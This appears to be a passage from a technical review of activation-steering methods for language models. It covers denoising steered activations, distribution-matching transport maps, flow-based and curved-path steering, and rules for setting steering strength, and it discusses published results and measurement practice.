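The network receives zₜ and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until t = 0.

To repair a steered activation, Luo and colleagues start partway along this path:

1. Add the steering vector and standardise the result.
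2. Mix it half and half with fresh noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Undo the standardisation.

The noise hides the finer details of the activation, including some of the unnatural ones, and the denoiser replaces them with details typical of natural activations. More noise allows a larger correction but destroys more of the original.

If natural activations were exactly Gaussian, a perfect denoiser starting from t = 0.5 would keep a fraction √(λ/(λ + 1)) of any displacement along a principal direction with variance λ. It would keep 95% where λ is 9, 71% where λ is 1, and 10% where λ is 0.01. Denoising would then act like a PCA projection with a gradual cut-off. Like that projection, it would not correct specifically for excessive distances, because the fraction it keeps doesn't depend on the displacement's length. Any further benefit has to come from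 non-Gaussian structure that the GLP has learned.

### How natural are its samples?

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, the same measure that FID applies to image features. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation σ, it is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

and the version for vectors also compares the correlations between entries. Two samples of real activations don't score exactly 0, because each sample is finite, so their distance serves as a floor. For comparison, the researchers also measured a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of real activations.

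| Activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second sample of real ones (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by the GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The autoencoder had the easier task, because it started from real activations while the GLP started from noise. In Llama 1B, the GLP still came much closer to the floor than the autoencoder did. In Llama 8B, which most of the steering tests used, the GLP was only slightly better.

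A low Fréchet distance is also limited evidence that activations are natural, because the measure compares only means and covariances. Gaussian activations with the right mean and covariance would score close to the floor, yet Finlayson and colleagues showed that most layers respond differently to such activations than to natural ones. Plots of the first two principal components are an even weaker test, and in them both the GLP's samples and the autoencoder's reconstructions looked much like real activations.

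A test inside the language model is more informative. Luo and colleagues added noise to real activations at level 0.5, denoised them and put them back at nearly every position in a text. This raised Llama 8B's loss by 0.05 (about 5% in perplexity), compared with 0.20 (about 22%) when they used the autoencoder's reconstructions. The GLP therefore preserves most of the information the later layers use, but it makes the model's predictions somewhat worse even when the original activations need no repair.

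### Fluency at equal concept strength

Luo and colleagues ran three steering tests with and without denoising. In each, they varied the steering strength and had a language model judge how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Plotting a curve of concept against fluency for each method lets us compare them at equal fluency, even if denoising weakens the steering. Denoising with the GLP improved the curve in all three tests.

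The first test added a difference of means for positive sentiment to Llama 1B's activations, and denoising helped most at r ≥ 1. A larger test on Llama 8B used 1,000 openings and replaced the judge with a sentiment classifier and the model's own probabilities. Denoising improved the results for both positive and negative sentiment. In one example, the model kept repeating that it had been a very good student when steered with the plain vector, but went on to describe a favourite story when denoising was applied.

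The second test used 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, and the third used persona vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in the instruction-tuned Llama 8B. The GLP had learned from the base version of that model, so it transferred reasonably well.

Denoising with the GLP reduced the damage from strong steering but did not remove it. Sentiment steering was as fluent at r = 1.6 with the GLP as at r = 1.2 without it. Evil-persona steering was as fluent at a multiplier of 3 with the GLP as at 2 without it, but that fluency was only 34 out of 100, and the text was strange in both versions.

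### What the gain shows about the cause

Weaker steering can't explain this gain on its own. If denoising only shortened the added vector by 30%, a smaller α would have the same effect and both methods would produce the same curve, but the GLP's curve was better. Steering also improved as the GLP's training compute increased, which suggests that an accurate model of natural activations matters and that adding noise is not enough.

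This is the best evidence so far that leaving the natural distribution causes part of the damage, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanations. The denoiser may also remove some of the unrelated features in the steering vector, which would reduce crowding because less is added to the activation. Luo and colleagues matched the concept in the *text*, but separating these explanations would also require holding the activation's concept score and norm fixed. They compared the GLP only with unrepaired steering, so we don't know how much of the gain a PCA projection would have achieved.

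The GLP processes each token separately, without information about the surrounding text. It can turn a steered activation into one that would be natural in some context, but the activations it produces for neighbouring tokens may be inconsistent with each other. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also suggest giving the GLP the unsteered activation as an extra input so that it preserves more of the original.

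The repair takes roughly eight times as much computation per token as running Llama 8B itself, because it uses 20 passes through a GLP with 3.4 billion parameters.

### Matching distributions instead of means

Another approach is to choose an intervention that keeps activations within the natural distribution. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) start by observing that adding a difference of means gives the target's average but keeps the source's spread. Suppose one entry of the activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in toxic text, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in harmless text. A value of 4 is two standard deviations above the toxic mean. Adding the difference in means, 3, gives 7, which is four standard deviations above the harmless mean.

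A transport map corrects the spread as well:

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b / σ_a) · (a − m_a)

This turns 4 into 5, two standard deviations above the harmless mean. Rodríguez and colleagues use a closely related formula, which they call Linear-AcT. For each entry, they sort each set's values, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line T through the pairs. The steered value is (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where λ = 1 means full transport.

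The maps treat each entry separately, so they don't match the joint distribution. Applying a line with a positive slope to each entry leaves the correlation between any two entries unchanged. If two entries rise together in toxic text but move in opposite directions in harmless text, they still rise together in the transported activations. For activations with 4,096 entries, matching all the correlations would require estimating about 8 million of them from a few hundred sentences. The researchers also fit the lines to averages over the tokens of each sentence, which vary less than single activations.

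They compared Linear-AcT with a plain difference of means, fitted in the same way, on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Difference of means | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
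| Difference of means | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Correcting the spread didn't help here, and in Gemma it slightly raised perplexity. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT was ahead by 0.9 percentage points in Gemma and 0.3 in Llama. Its advantage was clearest when the researchers made Gemma write about specific concepts. Linear-AcT worked best at about λ = 1, as the theory predicts, and the concept then appeared in 87% of the sentences. The difference of means had to be scaled to about 2.5 times its natural length. The map adds no overhead when the model runs, because the researchers can merge it into the model's existing weights.

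### Learning the displacement

Flow-based steering replaces the single added vector with several small steps, each of which depends on where the previous one ended. In the version by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, a trained network v receives the current activation, the time and a description of the concept in words. The update is

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, concept)

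with N = 3 steps and a total time T that sets the strength. If v always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary addition.

Jin and colleagues trained the network to make the language model produce text that shows the concept. At no point did they train it to keep activations natural. They tested it on AxBench, where overall scores run from 0 to 2. These scores are for concepts that the network saw in training:

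| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Linear-AcT, same layer | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Flow-based steering | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Xu and colleagues reported 1.06 for a difference of means in the 9B model with ten concepts, so only scores from the same set-up are comparable. For concepts absent from training, flow-based steering still scored 1.015 and 1.113. Its output also stayed fluent over a wide range of strengths at which the other methods collapsed.

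The curved path accounts for only part of this advantage. With a single step, which is a straight line, the score for new concepts in the smaller model was 0.837, far above the score for a difference of means. Three steps raised it to 1.015, and ten gave 1.020. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from a displacement that adapts to the activation and the surrounding tokens. The result shows that steering can be strong and fluent at once, though natural activations may not be the reason.

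The network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one. It had to be trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts before it outperformed prompting on new ones. A difference of means needs no training, only examples of the one concept.

### Curved paths

If a concept's activations lie on a curve, steering could follow that curve. For example, if the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22% of the radius from the centre, where no natural activations lie. The arc between them passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

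*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares how paths along the curve of activations and straight paths affect the model's output. The curved paths kept the output close to natural patterns, while the straight ones led through unnatural patterns. The researchers also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path resembled the curve they had found from the activations alone, with an R² of 0.77.

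This is good evidence that straight lines are wrong for concepts with a known circular or linear order. Most concepts that people want to steer have no such order, so it is unclear which curve to follow. To get around this, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from the activations with an autoencoder, without labels. Even for weekdays, a smooth curve isn't quite right. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found separate clusters with little between them, so an arc from one day to the next still crosses a gap.

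Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a method that needs only two sets of examples. It uses kernel PCA, which is equivalent to extending each activation with products of its entries and then applying ordinary PCA. A straight line in the extended space can be a curve in the original one. For each new token, the method

1. maps the activation h into the reduced space and back again, and stores the difference between h and the result as a residual,
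2. adds the difference of means in the reduced space,
3. maps the new point back approximately, and
4. adds the residual.

The residual preserves the token's own content, which a plain projection would remove. But the residual comes from the starting point and may not fit the new one.

Raval and colleagues compared this curved method with a difference of means in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, two small instruction-tuned models. On multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking, the curved method had a larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, for instance, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the difference of means. On tone in free-form answers, the curved method did better in three comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. In Llama, it raised rudeness by 26 points out of 100, against 86 for the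 difference of means.

These scores measure the effect on the behaviour, not the quality of the text, so they can't show whether following a curve reduces damage. The strengths are also hard to compare, because α has different units in the two spaces. In Phi, the difference of means never changed a multiple-choice probability by more than 3 points, perhaps because the added vector was too short.

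Their experiment on artificial data has a similar problem. They placed two classes of points on spheres and found that straight-line steering moved points far off the surface when the curvature was high. But they raised the curvature by shrinking the radius from 100 to 0.5 and kept the same range of steering strengths, so at high curvature the steps may have been far too long for any straight-line method.

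The method also takes more data and computation. The researchers used 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per concept, and the method has to map into the reduced space and back for each generated token.

### A network with built-in filters

Some networks correct small displacements by themselves, and a designer could strengthen this correction by building a filter into every layer. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network, the ParityTransformer. Before each MLP layer, a bottleneck selects 48 directions from a fixed list of about 35,000 and rebuilds the activation from those alone. Mack and colleagues argue that later layers can therefore discard the off-manifold parts of a steered activation.

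The researchers tested this with 100 simple concepts such as religion and war. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ParityTransformer reached a concept score of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer steered through a sparse autoencoder. Both scores are very low, though the ParityTransformer's fluency declined more slowly. The researchers steered every layer of the ParityTransformer but only one layer of the ordinary model, choosing whichever worked better for each. That is fair as a practical comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

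The filter may also be incomplete. It is applied only before the MLP layers, so attention layers still receive the unfiltered residual stream. And 48 permitted directions can form a combination that never occurs in natural text, a weakness PCA shares. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for an ordinary transformer of similar ability, and the method can't repair an existing model.

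### Typical activations in the wrong place

Even if a projection returned every steered activation to the natural distribution, the result could still be wrong for the text. In one test, Luo and colleagues added an autoencoder direction for proper nouns and significant dates while Llama 8B was solving a cubic equation. Without denoising, the model produced a long list of multiple-choice options. With denoising, it wrote about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983. The denoised output matches the concept better and reads more like prose, but neither output solves the equation.

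A denoiser may undo the steering if the intended behaviour is rare. Suppose natural activations form two equally wide clusters, one for a common behaviour with 90% of the activations and one for a rare behaviour with 10%, and steering moves an activation from the common cluster to the midpoint between them. By Bayes' rule, a natural activation at the midpoint is nine times as likely to belong to the common cluster as to the rare one, so an accurate denoiser will tend to move the steered activation back towards the common cluster. Stronger steering would move it past the midpoint, but if ordinary text hardly ever shows the intended behaviour, there may be no cluster on the other side, and the denoiser then removes the behaviour the researcher was trying to add.

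## How large should an added mean vector be?

No single length suits every concept, layer and model. The mean vector's own length is a sensible starting point, but it is often too short to produce the behaviour. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the length, and the better ones account for what real activations look like.

### The same coefficient can nudge or overwrite

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that systematic guidance on coefficients is limited and cites a finding that steering scales below 50 preserve a model's capabilities. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) tests coefficients from −10 to 10. Neither range is much use for a different vector or model, because the length added is the coefficient times the vector's norm. The table shows the effect of a coefficient of 5 in four cases, assuming the vector is perpendicular to the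 activation.

| Norm of the vector | Norm of the activation | r | Turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 0.08 | 5° |
| 6 | 300 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 6 | 60 | 0.50 | 27° |
| 30 | 60 | 2.50 | 68° |

In the last case, the original content shrinks to 37% of its usual size in the next layer's input.

Raw coefficients can also produce a false result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. When they used a raw difference of means and one fixed coefficient, the effect grew with model size, as though larger models were easier to steer. But the vector's norm varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's norm, with no clear relation to model size. When they set the added length as a fraction of the activation's norm, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts,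 they found no significant trend with model size.

The trend also lost its significance when Wu and colleagues kept the raw units but used a stricter measure of the effect, so the units weren't the only cause. With only five models, they couldn't rule out a moderate increase with size.

### Adding the vector at its natural length

The simplest rule is to use a coefficient of 1, so that the examples alone determine the added vector's length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at their raw length for this reason.

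Suppose activations have an average norm of 60. The differences between single pairs of examples have norm 12, and the mean of these differences has norm 6. For a perpendicular vector, the coefficient has these effects:

| Coefficient | Length added | r | Turn | New norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 60.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.2 | 11.3° | 61.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 67.1 |

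Should the researcher aim for 6, the length of the mean, or 12, the length of a single difference? If s is the mean of the differences Δᵢ, their average component along s is

(1/n) · Σ (Δᵢ · s) / ‖s‖ = ‖s‖ = 6.

So real pairs differ by 6 along this direction on average. The rest of a typical difference, about √(144 − 36) ≈ 10.4, lies in other directions that vary from pair to pair.

Using a length of 6 assumes that the shared part is enough to produce the behaviour, and that the examples express the concept about as strongly as the researcher wants. Using a length of 12 makes the total change as large as in a real pair, but all of it is in the shared direction and is twice as large as a real pair's change in that direction. The longer vector makes sense if later layers ignore small changes, or if the parts that cancelled in the average also helped produce the behaviour and more of the shared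 part can replace them.

The natural length has often been too short. Tuning the strength helped when Finlayson and colleagues steered from English into Chinese, and Rodríguez and colleagues needed about 2.5 times the natural length to make Gemma write about a concept. But 12 isn't a good general target, because that number depends on whatever else differs within the pairs, such as the answer letters in Braun's questions.

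The spread of the single differences along s is more informative. If their standard deviation along s is 6, a shift of 12 is only one standard deviation above average. If it is 2, the same shift is three standard deviations above average, and real pairs would rarely differ that much.

Even the 6 may be too high if it comes from few examples. With ten pairs, the formula for noise puts the true mean at about 4.9. (The √n correction doesn't belong here: with 250 pairs, it would stretch the vector to about 95, which is longer than the activation.)

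### A fraction of the activation's norm

Another rule discards the vector's length and sets r directly:

h ← h + c · N · v/‖v‖

where N is the average norm at the layer and c is the chosen fraction. This is the rule that Wu and colleagues used to compare models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports strength in the same unit, after scaling the vectors for seven behaviours to a common length at each layer.

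One token with a very large norm can inflate the average norm. If a text has 99 tokens of norm 60 and a first token of norm 3,000, the average norm is about 89, so a nominal c of 0.1 gives the ordinary tokens an r of 0.15. Using the median norm instead avoids this problem.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses a slightly different rule that scales each vector to the norm of the layer's mean activation. That norm depends on the shared offset. With activations of norm 60, a coefficient of 1 gives r = 0.7 if the mean has norm 42, but 0.2 if it has norm 12. The rule therefore makes coefficients comparable across behaviours within a layer, but not across models with different offsets.

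An informal proposal from 2026 sets the length at each layer to N/√d, where d is the number of entries in an activation, because a random direction typically has about this much overlap with an activation. With 4,096 entries, r is about 0.016 per layer, so adding vectors at sixteen layers could bring the total up to about 0.25 if the norm stayed constant. But a concept direction isn't random, and the formula still needs a multiplier chosen by trial, so it is best treated as a way to spread steering evenly over layers.

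Setting r makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't show which r is right. Wu and colleagues found that the effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then declined. Setting r also doesn't account for how strongly the examples differ. If one concept's mean difference has norm 6 and another's has norm 3, a shift of 6 is the natural size for the first but twice the natural size for the second.

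### Matching real examples

A third rule gives each token the amount of the concept that real examples have. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made vectors for instructions such as "Answer using lowercase letters only" by comparing the same requests with and without the instruction. With u as the vector scaled to length 1, they add

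c = z̄ − h · u

units of u to each activation h. Here z̄ is the average component along u at the last token of prompts that contain the instruction. An activation with too little of the component gets more, and one with too much loses some.

This rule and a coefficient of 1 agree on average. When a prompt without the instruction has an average h · u, z̄ − h · u equals the norm of the difference of means. The two rules differ only for tokens whose h · u starts above or below that average.

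Stolfo and colleagues tested four models with 163 prompts about format and language. When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, steering raised the share of answers that followed it from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt did mention it, steering gave a statistically significant improvement only in Phi-3. Both results compare steering with no steering, so they show that the vector works with this rule, but not that the rule beats a fixed coefficient. For answer length, the researchers chose c by hand because they wanted to vary how short the answers were. For including or avoiding particular words, they refined c with a small search.

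The target has to come from examples of the same behaviour. Vogels and colleagues tested a related method, MERA, which adds just enough of the vector to reach a minimum component along it. They calibrated that minimum on spam messages and then used it in a test of refusals. Perplexity with MERA averaged 14.5 over six models, compared with 5.1 for plain addition with a coefficient of 1.

Matching the component also gives every token the same value, which removes natural variation. It accounts for only one direction, so the result can still be an unnatural combination of features.

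### Going as far as the natural distribution allows

Vogels and colleagues propose In-Distribution Steering, which checks several directions at once. It uses the largest α for which the steered activation still passes their 95th-percentile test for the target behaviour.

Let p be the activation's position relative to the target average and q the steering vector, both reduced with PCA and rescaled by the target's spread. The steered activation is then at p + αq, and its distance from the average must not exceed the cut-off ε. Solving ‖p + αq‖² = ε² for the larger root gives

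α = [−p·q + √((p·q)² − ‖q‖²(‖p‖² − ε²))] / ‖q‖².

If the expression under the root is negative, the steering line misses the permitted region, and the method uses the point on the line closest to that region, where α = −p·q/‖q‖².

A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from the earlier rules. Suppose the component along the concept averages 4 in contrasting activations and 10 in activations for the concept, where its standard deviation is 2. The table gives the length each rule adds.

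| Component before steering | Coefficient 1 | Matching real examples | In-Distribution Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 6 | −6 | −2.1 |

Matching real examples moves every token to 10, the centre of the target distribution, while In-Distribution Steering moves it to 13.9, the far edge. The second method therefore keeps activations inside the limit but makes nearly all of them as unusual as the limit allows. With several dimensions, a token that is already unusual in other ways gets less steering.

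Vogels and colleagues compared the method with plain addition in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of answers that steering corrected, out of those that lacked the desired behaviour before steering. If steering made the answers worse overall, the score is negative and its size is the share of good answers that steering spoiled. The table shows averages over the six models for free-form answers.

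| Behaviour | Coefficient 1: score | Coefficient 1: perplexity | In-Distribution: score | In-Distribution: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| Hallucination | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.25 | 4.5 |

In-Distribution Steering steered much more strongly than a coefficient of 1 towards short-sightedness and hallucination, with a modest rise in perplexity. For refusal, a coefficient of 1 did as well or slightly better in three of the six models and had lower perplexity in all six. Steering was also meant to correct wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In-Distribution Steering instead made 49% of Qwen-2.5-7B's correct answers wrong, while a coefficient of 1 corrected 7% of the wrong ones.

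Some of In-Distribution Steering's advantage may come from steering more. In Gemma-2-2B, its average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 0.33 for short-sightedness, compared with 0.08 for plain addition, presumably because plain addition acted on few layers. For refusal, where the two methods did about equally well, the averages were closer, at 0.12 and 0.08. The only other fixed strength in the comparison, 1.5, did little better on short-sightedness and hallucination, and worse on refusal.

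It is also unclear how much the limit itself helps keep the text fluent. The standard setting keeps only 40% of the variance, so the check misses most of the ways an activation can be unnatural. A looser cut-off gave slightly stronger steering, but the researchers did not report how it affected fluency.

### Steering only where it is needed

Strength can also depend on whether a token needs steering at all. In Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, a small classifier at each layer estimates the probability g that an activation comes from unwanted text, and the update becomes

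h ← h + g(h) · λ · v, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + b)))

where λ is the overall strength, and θ and b come from training. A token with g = 0.9 gets nine times as much steering as one with g = 0.1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They then compared a difference of means with and without this gate. For each method, they chose the strength with the lowest toxicity that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

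| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | Plain | Gated | Perplexity: unsteered | Plain | Gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 13.65 | 14.27 | 14.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 14.81 | 15.52 | 14.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 10.66 | 11.12 | 11.02 |

The gate reduced toxicity by a further 23 to 37% without a larger increase in perplexity, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence for steering selectively. But Wikipedia and MMLU are mostly harmless text, where the gate should be nearly closed, so tests on them can't show what happens to text that is steered.

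In a less encouraging example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content, with λ = 2 for the gated version and λ = 1 for the plain one. On an unrelated story about an old man, the gated model continued normally, while the plain one drifted into programming. But on a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model produced a garbled passage about a text file. The gate determines where steering is applied, but λ can still be too large in those places.

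Other rules use different signals. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the strength when an activation already aligns with the behaviour, and turns steering off when the prompt is too unlike the examples. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that depend only on position, such as steering the first few tokens or letting the strength decay. Finlayson and colleagues also set the strength per token, by looking for a stable region along the steering direction.

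### Searching within a limit

A researcher can also search for the strength directly, and theory helps narrow the range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses differences of means in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. It finds that the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) increases in proportion to α² when α is near 0. The increase has no term proportional to α because the trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. In the worked example, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 would therefore quadruple the increase in loss, and raising it from 1 to 5 would multiply the increase by 25, as long as the approximation holds.

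At very large α, the added vector dominates the activation, so after normalisation the output no longer depends on the prompt, and the loss levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw both patterns in real models, using a million tokens of web text. They suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that expresses the concept most while keeping damage within a fixed limit.

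Raj tested a similar procedure in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For seven behaviours, each steered up and down, he looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit, after allowing for sampling error. He then tested the chosen strengths on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, no strength qualified for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the new tests of both behaviour and accuracy. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed.

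Most of the failures at the strict limit came from the accuracy tests. The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on new questions. But Raj points out that with a limit this strict, sampling error alone can make a setting fail.

### What to measure before trusting a result

Six measurements would make most steering results much easier to interpret:

- **Agreement between examples.** Divide the norm of the mean by the average norm of the single differences. In the worked example this is 6/12 = 0.5. A much lower value is a warning sign.
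- **Relative strength.** Calculate r for each token and report its range, with the first token listed separately.
- **Norm after addition.** Compare it with the range of natural norms at the same layer. An unusual norm is a warning, but not proof of damage, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that extra length reduced the damage at high concept scores.
- **Concept score.** Measure it before and after steering, and compare it with the scores of real examples.
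- **Fluency.** Measure perplexity and repetition, and read some of the output, preferably next to that of a model prompted to show the same behaviour.
- **A random vector of equal norm.** Run it through the same tests, including those for fluency.

Comparing the mean vector with a random vector shows whether the effect depends on the vector's direction or only on its size. Raj tried 20 random vectors at each of 109 settings. The mean vectors changed the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of equal norm changed it by about 0.1. Since networks often respond less to random directions, he also rescaled the random vectors to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the mean vector did. Their average effect on the behaviour was still close to zero.

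Tests of damage should include tasks that weren't used to choose the strength. Raj found that at the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by an average of 10 points. Most of the individual drops weren't statistically clear, because the test used only 64 questions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, with the largest rises where r was largest. Some of Llama 3.1's steered answers also hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, which a multiple-choice test couldn't have shown.
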